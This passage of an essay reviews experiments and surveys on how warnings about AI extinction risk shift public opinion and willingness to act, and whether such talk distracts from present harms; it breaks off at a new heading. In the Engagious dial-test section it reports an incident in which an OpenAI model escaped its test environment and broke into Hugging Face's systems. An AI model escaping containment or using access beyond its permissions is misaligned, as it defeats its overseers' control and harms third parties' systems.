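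So the same increase in closeness had very different effects on what people wanted done. Ashkinaze and colleagues expected satellites to do better because the subject is less politically divisive. In the science-funding experiment, people who already knew the issue barely changed their attitudes. If AI follows the same pattern, personal stories would have worked best before most people had heard the arguments and before the parties took sides. However, the experiments did not measure whether people acted on their views.

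### What carries over to AI

A smoker who quits reduces his own risk whatever other smokers do, but a voter who phones her senator about AI gets almost no protection from her own call, because the outcome depends on legislators, companies and other governments. It is easy to convince her that she can make the call but hard to convince her that it will matter. This is a problem for campaigners because, in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis, only the belief that the action will work made a difference.

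About 80% of the messages in that analysis concerned health. The 11 comparisons on environmental and social issues, where one person's action also counts for little, had an average effect of only 0.06. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an effect of 0.24 for a similar group of 13 samples, but their figure included attitudes, which are easier to change than behavior. Both groups are small, but together they suggest that fear does less to make people act on a shared problem than on a private one.

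Fear changes opinions more readily than behaviour, but this is less of a problem for AI than for smoking because attitudes matter more. Disapproving of cigarettes doesn't make a smoker healthier unless he quits. But politicians can more safely vote for AI regulation when more voters favour it, even if those voters never call them.

Fear appeals had a larger effect when they recommended doing something once, such as getting a vaccination (an effect size of 0.43), than when they recommended a lasting habit (0.21). Campaigners may therefore do better by asking people to make one call before a vote than by asking them to become activists, although controlling AI will presumably take more than one vote.

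Some listeners do have power over how AI is built. A member of Congress can write a bill, and an engineer can refuse to work on a model. Witte's model implies that a frightening message should be more productive with them than with the public, which fits Mowshowitz's account of how Soares and Yudkowsky's book persuaded Greg Casar. But the fear-appeal research provides little evidence about such people. In the 2015 meta-analysis, 145 of the 248 samples were made up of university students, and their intentions to floss or wear sunscreen are a poor predictor of what a legislator will do.

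If Brin's claim about despair means that a single warning without a remedy paralyses people, the evidence is against it, because on average such warnings moved people slightly in the intended direction. But in about four-fifths of the samples in the 2015 meta-analysis, researchers measured the effect on the same day. People who have been reading about AI and extinction since 2023 have heard the warning many times, often without a believable remedy, and same-day measurements can't show how that affects them.

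## Experiments with messages about AI risk

Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have tested warnings about AI, so we no longer have to extrapolate from experiments on sunscreen and cigarettes. But the results are easy to misquote because the studies measured different things. Some measured which message people found most appealing, others tested whether a message changed what people believed, and a few measured whether people acted, for example by signing a petition. Someone might find a warning about her job more gripping than one about extinction, yet become more worried about extinction and do nothing about either.

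### Fear, hope or both

For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna Roniger randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. One was a control group, and the others each read a different article warning that future AI could cause a catastrophe, either because someone misused it or because it got out of control. The fearful article described only the risks, the hopeful one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope. Because even the hopeful article was a warning, the experiment didn't compare warning people with reassuring them.

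Participants rated the existential risk from AI from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The fearful article raised ratings the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. Compared with the control group, the fearful article cut the share who answered 1 by two-thirds and raised the share who answered 7 from 2% to 9%. It also increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development more than the other articles did.

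Support for regulation followed a different pattern. Roniger asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Readers of all three articles supported this more than the control group did, and readers of the hopeful article supported it most, but the differences between the three articles were not statistically significant. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 300 people, and a comparison between two groups that small will often miss a difference of less than 0.2 standard deviations. The hopeful article may therefore have had a slight advantage or none.

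The hopeful article seems to have worked partly because its readers found it credible and thought regulation would be effective. This fits the evidence from fear appeals that people respond better when they believe in the remedy. Readers who felt more afraid also supported regulation more, yet the mixed article, which roughly frightened people and then offered a remedy, did not do best. Fear may not have caused the greater support, because Roniger randomly assigned the articles but could not randomly assign how afraid readers felt. People who already worried about AI may have felt more fear and wanted more regulation whatever they read.

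Roniger probably surveyed people in the summer of 2023, since she copied questions from polls of that year and had only one summer for the work. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of British adults who see more risks than benefits in AI rose by 4%, to more than half, according to Roar News. By June 2026, majorities in both American parties preferred mandatory safety standards, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). An article that persuaded people to support regulation in 2023 would now reach many who already support it.

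Roniger calls the work "highly imperfect". She tested many things without firm hypotheses, so some of her results are more likely to be flukes. She also used only one article for each tone, so any apparent difference between the effects of fear and hope may be due to other differences between the articles.

In a larger American experiment in May 2024, some participants read a mock news article about AI's benefits, others read one about its risks, and a control group read only a definition of AI. Both articles covered jobs, health care, public safety and education, so the experiment mostly tested messages about ordinary harms. On seven-point scales, the risk article lowered people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.80 points, twice as much as the benefits article raised them. The risk article also increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, while the benefits article had no detectable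 effect on it. But readers of the risk article also lost some faith (0.22 points) in science's ability to solve problems without creating new ones, which is a drawback for anyone who hopes that careful research will make AI safe.

The comparison may make the articles look more effective than they were. The researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, a rule that could not apply to the control group, which had no article to read. That left 1,330 people in the control group, 829 readers of the good news and 877 readers of the bad. If the three groups started out the same size, the researchers excluded over a third of the people who got an article and kept those who were willing to read it.

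Shorter messages may have much less effect. An earlier experiment tested a one-sentence warning that AI brings many dangers and could lead to the end of humanity. Of the people who read it, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of people who read no message.

### How far a warning moves people's estimates

Other researchers have asked people to estimate the chance that AI destroys humanity, both before and after showing them a warning. Alexia Georgiadis did this in 2023 with 500 American and Dutch people for the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise public awareness of such dangers. Her warnings were real news articles and videos, including a CNN item about Stephen Hawking's fears. According to the group's *Paper Summary*, participants' average estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised it more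 than articles did.

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* (Katja Grace, 2024) reports a much smaller effect. Grace and Nathan Young gave each person one of eleven short arguments, including one control. In their main poll of 500 Americans, 20% raised their estimate of the risk, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. Grace calls the project "small and scrappy", and with about 45 people per argument it could hardly show which argument works best.

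Grace and Young had been puzzled by an earlier round, in which 21 of 40 people lowered their estimates and only 7 raised them, even though those who lowered them often said they had found the argument fairly compelling. Grace now thinks this happened because they had listed counterarguments under each argument. When they removed these, estimates went up overall. People can therefore find an argument compelling and still move away from its conclusion, so appeal is not a good measure of persuasion. The round also suggests that most experiments overestimate the effect of warnings, since participants usually read a warning without a reply, whereas newspaper readers will also come across Pinker's side.

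Grace also found that people gave much lower estimates when they chose a range from a set of buttons than when they answered in other ways. This makes it risky to compare percentages across studies.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a test of a much longer and blunter warning. On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions at the end. Of the roughly 180 people present, 89 filled in the same survey before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity or permanently disempowers it rose from 50% to 70%.

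Most of that jump comes from how the survey recorded answers. Attendees picked one of seven ranges, such as 40–60% or 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its range, so the median couldn't land between 50% and 70%. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one, and 6 gave a lower one. The changes depended heavily on how much people had already heard about the subject.

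| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall among experts amounts to two people, so it means little. The pattern among everyone else resembles what Ashkinaze and colleagues found for science funding.

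The audience was also atypical. Its median estimate before the talk was 50%, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Some of that gap may exist because the Harvard respondents were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Forty people answered only the first survey, and they may have included those who were least impressed. Those who answered both had just listened to Soares, and some may have felt they ought to agree with him, even though their answers were anonymous. He was also reporting on the effect of his own book. There was no comparison group, so nobody can say how much of the change came from his arguments.

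Even taken at face value, the survey doesn't suggest that conversions like Greg Casar's are common. About seven more people put the risk at 40% or higher after the event than before it. But Casar read the book, and an hour-long event is a weaker test of whether the argument persuades people.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms changes how people think about it, and found little or no effect. To check whether reading a text could change opinions at all in one sitting, they also gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of extracts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms. These readers became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing can make AI safe. It was unclear whether they became more worried about humans losing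 control of AI.

The loss of confidence in testing matters because testing is one of the remedies that constructive critics of alarm usually offer. A warning that makes testing look useless could weaken the belief that gets frightened people to act. However, Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone, so the later questions themselves may have drawn gloomier answers. The change in views about AI's effect on society is better evidence because that question was the same both times. The researchers did not compare either change among the Doomsday readers with results from the hundreds of people in the same study who had read neutral articles.

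### Which warning people choose

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They asked which of 18 messages, three on each of six themes, would make respondents most likely to take an action such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did very well. Weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

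Trippenbach and colleagues used maximum difference scaling, a way of ranking a long list without asking anyone to sort it. Each question showed a participant four of the 18 messages, picked at random, and she chose the most compelling and the least compelling of the four. Each participant answered 15 questions, so she saw 60 messages, counting repeats. With 1,063 participants that makes 63,780 showings, or about 3,540 for each message. A simple way to score a message is:

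score = (times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) ÷ times shown

Suppose, with invented counts, that people chose a message about jobs as best 1,200 times and as worst 500 times. Its score would be (1,200 − 500) ÷ 3,540, or about 0.20. A message about extinction chosen as best 600 times and as worst 1,300 times would score about −0.20.

Forcing people to choose between messages has an advantage over asking them to rate each one, because many people will give high marks to everything. But each question yields exactly one best and one worst, so the scores of all the messages must average roughly zero. Some messages would score above zero and others below it even if all 18 were superb or all 18 were useless. A low score shows that people preferred the other messages, but not whether this one would have changed their minds.

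This survey therefore doesn't contradict Roniger's experiment. Someone could rank extinction below jobs every time Trippenbach and colleagues asked, and still raise their rating of existential risk from 3 to 5 after reading Roniger's fearful article. Roniger compared people who had read a warning with people who hadn't, whereas everyone in the ranking survey read one. A ranking can't establish Trippenbach and colleagues' conclusion that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public".

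People can also accept that a danger is real without ranking it above other problems. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that 59% of the public agreed with the 2023 statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 26% disagreed. Among those who disagreed, the most common reason, given by 36%, was that other problems, such as climate change, mattered more. People who gave this reason may well believe that the risk exists.

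Still, a ranking is useful to anyone who has one leaflet to print or ten seconds of a stranger's attention, and so must choose between AI messages. Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme mattered more than the wording. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about extinction, though such weapons also threaten enormous numbers of people, so the size of the threat doesn't seem to put people off. A likelier explanation is that people can picture a bomb. Names may work in a similar way. In Rethink Priorities' *Testing framings of EA and longtermism*, people generally liked specific causes such as AI safety better than broad ideas. Longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now, was consistently less popular than the other terms.

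Trippenbach and colleagues prefer psychological explanations. They argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to care about dangers unconnected to their own lives. They concede that they have no direct evidence of this for AI, and the fear-appeal experiments gave little support to the claim that people avoid reminders of death. Three messages are also a small sample of what one could say about extinction. One message about an AI therapist lowered the average for the whole mental-health theme, and a badly worded message could have done the same for extinction.

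Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to start with jobs and children, and to use the resulting pressure to win independent audits, safety tests before release and legal liability. These measures would also restrain more dangerous systems, so the strategy does not ignore extinction. They admit that the effort could get no further than parental controls for chatbots. Campaigning on jobs is also difficult because people in their focus groups cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

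A campaigner who fears that AI could cause human extinction can begin by talking about chatbots that harm children without breaching the duty of candour, provided he eventually raises extinction too.

### From concern to action

The British research group Social Change Lab described a "mobilization gap" in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal on Manifund. Polls kept finding that majorities were worried about AI and wanted stronger regulation, but hardly anyone demonstrated, pressured politicians or joined a campaign. The group proposed to test messages about different harms and to measure what people did as well as what they said.

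In March 2026, Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults in Britain to read about AI harms and then measured their willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a technology entrepreneur, gives the main results. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job loss scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

The British study is better evidence against leading with extinction than the American ranking, because people read about a harm at some length before answering. Extinction came last in both countries, using quite different methods. Messages about jobs did less well in Britain than in America, but Trippenbach and colleagues didn't test environmental messages alongside them. The index probably sets the strongest harm at 100 and measures the others against it. If so, a score of 14 doesn't mean that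 14% of people would act, or that reading about extinction made anyone less willing to act.

By the end of the British trial, over a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. A signature is better evidence than a stated intention, but the figure covers everyone in the trial, so it doesn't show that people who had read about extinction signed less often.

Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the trial. This is a problem for alarmists, who mostly try to provoke fear, and for advocates of calm. People get angry when they can blame someone for a harm, and most accounts of a superintelligence that destroys humanity by accident have no obvious culprit. A speaker could supply one by stressing that a few companies are choosing to take the risk. But angry people may have been more willing to act before they read anything, so it would take another experiment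 to find out whether making people angry gets them to sign.

The LessWrong post also cites supporting evidence from outside the laboratory. In February 2026, about 300 people came to a London protest by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk. It was the group's largest protest ever. In the same period, over 1,800 people signed a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, and the project did not go ahead. The comparison is unfair, since signing a petition takes far less effort than travelling to a protest. The people in Pennsylvania also had a specific building to oppose and a local authority that could stop it, while PauseAI's supporters were asking a worldwide industry to change course.

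Internet searches give a rough idea of what makes people look for more information. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero after the extinction statement of May 2023 and after the international AI summit at Bletchley Park that November. They rose in August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, in a story about the dangers of chatbots. Search figures fluctuate with the news, and people who look up regulation may do nothing further about it. But like the experiments, the rise suggests that people respond more readily to an identifiable victim than to a forecast.

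### When a forecast becomes an event

The research firm Engagious used dial tests to study how Americans react to messages about existential risk from AI. Focus group participants listened to scripts about AI and turned a dial to show their reactions from moment to moment. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August, with separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women.

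The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Between the rounds, details emerged about an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the incident. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. They began to mention films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*, and talk of catastrophe no longer struck them as scaremongering.

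If this result holds up, it changes how to interpret the earlier surveys. Extinction may have come last in October 2025 partly because people had no real event to connect it with. Trippenbach and colleagues make a similar point about nuclear war, which campaigners could illustrate with Hiroshima. The result is also relevant to warnings by company executives, who are the least convincing sources for people who already distrust them.

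It is much weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, though. Engagious gives neither the number of participants nor their scores. Its August script also differed in other ways. It acknowledged that the danger sounded like Hollywood, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI dehumanises them. Either change could have made the rest of the script more believable.

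In July, Engagious found that focus group participants supported six specific policies, including government testing of AI systems, compulsory reports of incidents and an emergency off switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This suggests that campaigners don't need to frighten people about extinction to get them to approve of such rules. They may still need to if they want people to care enough about the rules to base their votes on them, which a focus group can't measure. Conservatives liked the specific measures much better than "more regulation", and some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them.

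Engagious recommends a script that begins with present harms, then covers the Hugging Face incident and future catastrophe, and ends with the policies. The script is both alarming and constructive, so its apparent success doesn't clearly favor either approach.

### Warnings for AI researchers

The people who build AI are a much smaller audience, and they can act on a warning directly. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 of them, mostly academics. He randomly assigned each person one of four readings and asked for their views on nine statements before and after. The first reading was an account of the dangers by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, and the second was Bill Joy's older essay on technological risks. The third, from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, was a vivid scenario set in the near future.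 The fourth, for comparison, was a *Wired* article about AI misuse that didn't mention extinction.

Concern rose slightly after the readings, but not by enough to rule out chance, and Field found no significant difference between the texts. He suggests that experts hold settled worldviews, in which AI is either a tool people can control or an agent they can't, and that one text is unlikely to shift them. That may be true, but only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 per reading if the groups were equal, and a sample that small could reveal only a large difference between the texts. On one important question, many people's agreement also had little room to increase, since 77% agreed beforehand that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

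Readers found Russell's text the most plausible and convincing, although Field couldn't show that it changed more minds than the other texts. Some participants wrote objections that Pinker would have agreed with. One participant complained that the reading offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and others objected to forecasts made by extending a line on a graph.

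Field also found that many experts didn't know the basic arguments. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Among those less familiar with it, 41% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, compared with 29% of those who knew it fairly well. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity, in which case explaining the ideas would help more than sounding the alarm. But a researcher who thinks the danger is absurd has little reason to read about it, so the scepticism could equally have come first. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed took part, and the sample included safety researchers from his own fellowship programme, who naturally knew the terms and worried about the risks.

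Vael Gates and Collin Burns had earlier looked at which materials on AI safety appeal to machine-learning researchers. According to Field's summary, the researchers preferred texts aimed at people like themselves, which tended to be written by other machine-learning researchers and to be more technical and less philosophical. The finding is about appeal, so it doesn't establish that technical texts change more minds. But it fits the warm reception for Russell, and it suggests that the message Engagious found so effective with the public, a simple story with echoes of *The Terminator*, would be a poor choice for an audience of engineers.

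## Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

In June 2023 the journal Nature published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) quotes the editors comparing talk of existential risk to a magician's sleight of hand, which draws attention away from the real issues. The editors also thought such talk would feed an arms race between nations. In an excerpt republished by the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social consequences, they complained that a narrow group of executives and technologists had come to dominate the debate while other communities were left out.

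"Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper, examined the harms of large language models, and its authors had objected to the pause letter in similar terms that March. In a reply published by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023), they wrote that it was "dangerous to distract ourselves" with an imagined AI utopia or apocalypse. They listed harms that the letter did not address: worker exploitation and data theft, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

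Neither text explains how the distraction is supposed to happen. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, four AI researchers, do so in a 2023 essay for the magazine Noema. They argue that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many risks, and funders have to choose what to support. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so they tend to focus on the same problems. If extinction becomes a global priority, the researchers conclude, it must take time and money from problems such as biased decisions, lost privacy and the effect of AI on workers.

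The hypothesis that talk of extinction distracts from present harms combines two claims. One is that people who hear about extinction care less about bias or job loss. The other is that governments, universities and foundations shift money, staff, expertise and legislative time away from work on such harms. Either could be true without the other, since voters might worry equally about both kinds of harm while their legislature has time for only one bill.

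### What people worry about after reading about extinction

The best evidence on individuals comes from three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, report them in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out the best-looking results afterwards.

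Each experiment had four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with their opening lines, one group about AI as a catastrophic risk, one about its present harms, and one about its benefits. The control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in style. They surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

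In the first experiment, participants rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question might mix up how probable an outcome is with how bad it would be, so in the second experiment they had participants rate separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. The third experiment included all three questions.

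The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms.

| Question about present harms | Scale | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
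| Is AI capable of causing them? | 1–5 | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Is AI capable of causing them? | 1–10 | not asked | not asked | +0.14 |
| How likely are they? | 1–10 | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How significant would they be? | 1–10 | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and only the rise of 0.18 is statistically significant after adjustment for that number. This result goes against the distraction hypothesis, because people who had read about extinction thought AI slightly more capable of causing present harms.

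The fall of 0.42 only just missed significance, and it is the best evidence in the study that distraction occurs. Perhaps losing a job seems less important to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. But the third experiment did not repeat the result. Its margin of error rules out a fall of more than about 0.2 points, and a simple average of the two experiments gives a fall of about 0.15 on a ten-point scale. The question may also be a poor one, because participants in the third experiment rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of present harms. Few people can believe that extinction would matter no more than biased software, so many participants were probably not taking the question literally.

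These results also count against the claim in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) that the public comes to accept present harms as the "inevitable price" of averting an apocalypse. If that were happening, people would probably rate present harms as less serious after reading about extinction, and on the whole they didn't. In the third experiment, they also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

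The experiments are a weaker test of salience, because people using rating scales don't have to rank one harm above another. Hoes and Gilardi included some ranking questions in the first two experiments, but they base their conclusion on the ratings. Their control group also read nothing, so the warnings didn't replace other news. On a real front page, a story about extinction may push out a story about bias that would have concerned readers.

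Hoes makes a weaker claim in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* than in the title of her paper. She says that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and treats the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The post makes a fair point about bias, though. Hoes described the warnings as "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper, so she is unlikely to have been hoping to find that they do not distract from present harms.

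### Laws, summits and money

Hoes and Gilardi surveyed members of the public, who don't allocate research grants or decide what a parliament debates. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) consider those decisions in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They reconstruct the distraction argument from what critics have said in the press. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects on companies and politicians, and its second is that if such talk has those effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today. For each effect, they ask whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would crowd out work on present harms.

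| Alleged effect | Does it happen? | Does talk of extinction cause it? | Would it crowd out present harms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. | They find no evidence. ChatGPT probably caused both the investment and the worry. | Not necessarily. The money could pay for work on both. |
| Technology executives dominate policy debates and ask to regulate themselves | Partly. Academics and civil society groups also take part. | Probably not. Executives in other industries have long had such influence. | It could. |
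| Companies steer discussion towards future risks | There is little evidence. | Probably not. Companies have other ways to limit criticism. | Somewhat, if they also play down current harms. |
| Politicians write laws for future AI | Not mainly. California has passed laws on deepfakes. | The evidence points the other way. California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk. | In principle. |

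They also reject the premise that these effects would cause distraction, because attention to one danger of AI can spread to others. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, but grant that there may be some distraction. For instance, someone worried about bias might want companies to remove prejudice from their training data, which someone worried about extinction might expect to achieve little.

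Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. His affiliation is a reason to check the paper's examples, and some of them don't fully support its argument. California's governor vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk, but legislators had already spent time on it. If they would otherwise have spent that time on biased hiring software, the bill was a distraction even though it failed.

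President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the extinction statement and since revoked, is better evidence. It dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and job displacement as well as larger dangers, which suggests that fear of extinction had not driven present harms out of federal policy. But nobody knows what the order would have contained without the warnings.

The agenda of the international summit at Bletchley Park that November fits the critics' account better. Of its four roundtables on risk, three were about subjects connected with existential risk, and one covered threats to democracy, human rights and fairness. The British organisers said other international and national processes were already dealing with present harms. Swoboda and colleagues think this choice of topics was natural for a global meeting, and compare it to a climate summit that leaves air pollution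 to others. That defence works only if the other processes got as much of ministers' time as they would have without the summit. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords, at least, called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

Grants to critics of the industry grew in 2023. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $0.57 million over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. It also gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years, up from $1 million over three years in 2021. In November ten American philanthropies announced that they would put more than $200 million into work on present harms, but they gave no timetable.

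These grants make it hard to believe that the warnings caused a sudden collapse in funding. They don't rule out a smaller loss, because foundations often decide on grants many months ahead and ChatGPT had made it easier to raise money for work on every kind of AI problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that spending on present harms rose from $20 million a year to $40 million after the warnings. If it would have reached $60 million without them, the warnings cost the field $20 million a year even though its budget doubled.

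The same problem affects the search data that Swoboda and colleagues cite. After the warnings of spring 2023, Google searches for algorithmic bias, AI ethics and most of the field's leading advocates and organisations rose or held roughly steady. Searches for copyright also rose, but after adjusting for general interest in AI, they were somewhat lower when searches for existential risk were higher. However, copyright covers far more than AI, and some other event could have affected searches for both copyright and existential risk.

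### Researchers

If talk of extinction drew researchers away from present harms, one might expect far more work on AI safety than on AI ethics. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and then a language model to search 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for work on either subject. They found 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 used only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both.

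The two fields were almost exactly the same size at these conferences over the whole period, but these totals don't show whether ethics lost ground after 2023. "Safety" in this count also includes work on making systems robust, much of which has nothing to do with extinction. And a count of published papers can't show whether some doctoral students would have studied bias if extinction had not been in the news.

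Roytburg and Miller's main finding is that the fields rarely mix. About 83% of collaborations were between people in the same camp. That could mean that few ethics researchers have been drawn away, or that those who were drawn away stopped working with their old colleagues. Roytburg and Miller do not try to settle which, because they study the division, not its cause. The division also seems less complete than it sounds, since just over half of the 4,564 people who had written at least two of the papers had used keywords from both fields. Many researchers could therefore move between the subjects without retraining, which would make diversion easier but also easier to reverse.

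### When a shift is a loss

Even proof that money or time had shifted would not settle the dispute, because people call something a distraction when they think it deserves less attention than it gets. Richards and colleagues think extinction by a rogue AI is very unlikely, and compare it to an asteroid strike, on which governments spend little because other problems are more pressing. They would let some research on it continue, but don't want it ranked with pandemics and nuclear war. Someone who puts the risk at 10% might see moving staff from work on bias to work on extinction as a sensible correction.

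The asteroid comparison works only if the risk from AI is tiny. Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He suggests a crude upper limit for that probability of about one in ten million, the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight. Leading AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe far higher, and he thinks Nature's editors lacked the expertise to dismiss them. This is a good argument against ignoring the risk, but it doesn't establish how many hours a regulator should take from other work, and Price wants one community to work on both kinds of harm.

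How much concern about extinction competes with concern about present harms depends on the remedy. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, by the AI researchers Brauner and Chan in TIME, argued that work on current problems could also help to prevent extinction. Their critics partly agree. Richards and colleagues favour research on AI systems that manipulate people, and this research would be useful against a chatbot scam or a superintelligence. DAIR endorsed the pause letter's call for watermarks on synthetic media. A regulator can pursue such measures without choosing between the two camps.

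Other remedies do conflict. Richards and colleagues point out that limiting the open release of AI models makes sense for preventing an autonomous AI beyond human control, but could hamper efforts to make AI systems transparent or prevent monopolies. A government that restricts open release for fear of extinction may therefore make a present harm worse, which is more serious than neglecting it. Evidence about attention or funding would not show this damage.

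### What would decide it

Critics repeated the charge in 2026. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports that Emily Bender, a linguist and co-author of "Stochastic Parrots", told the BBC that AI companies were saying "look over here" to hide environmental destruction and the exploitation of labour. Her co-author Timnit Gebru said in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) that executives talk about superintelligence instead of their faulty, unreliable systems. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a columnist complained in the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) that such warnings distract from job losses and the damage done by data centres. The column also describes politicians rushing to propose laws on AI research, but it doesn't show that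 they dropped any other bill to do so.

That autumn offers a better test than 2023, when the warnings came so soon after ChatGPT that their effects are hard to separate. Researchers could sort AI bills and hearings from the months before and after Coxon's resignation by the harm they addressed, then measure how much time legislators gave to each harm. A fall in the hours spent on jobs or bias would support the critics, especially if it was larger in places where extinction dominated the news. The November elections complicate the comparison in the United States because they also disrupted the legislative calendar.

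To test whether talk of extinction diverts money, the most useful records would be grant applications as well as the grants awarded. If foundations began to reject proposals on bias like those they once funded, and gave the money to work on extinction, that would be diversion even if the field were growing. To test whether it diverts expertise, researchers could follow the same people from year to year and see whether those who had published on ethics switched subjects after the warnings.

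An experiment could also test the mechanism that Richards and colleagues describe. Researchers could give some legislative staff a warning about extinction and others an article about something else, then ask them all to divide forty hours of committee time among several AI problems. Hoes and Gilardi's participants could rate every harm as serious, but the staff would have to take any time they gave to extinction from other problems, and their choices could show which ones.

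## Whether warnings help the AI industry

Bender and Gebru accuse AI executives of talking about extinction to hide the harm their companies already do. Other critics argue that the warnings also make those companies richer or more powerful, because a frightening product attracts money, companies can use fear of a rival's AI to justify rushing, and frightened politicians pass rules that suit the largest companies.

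### Warnings as advertising

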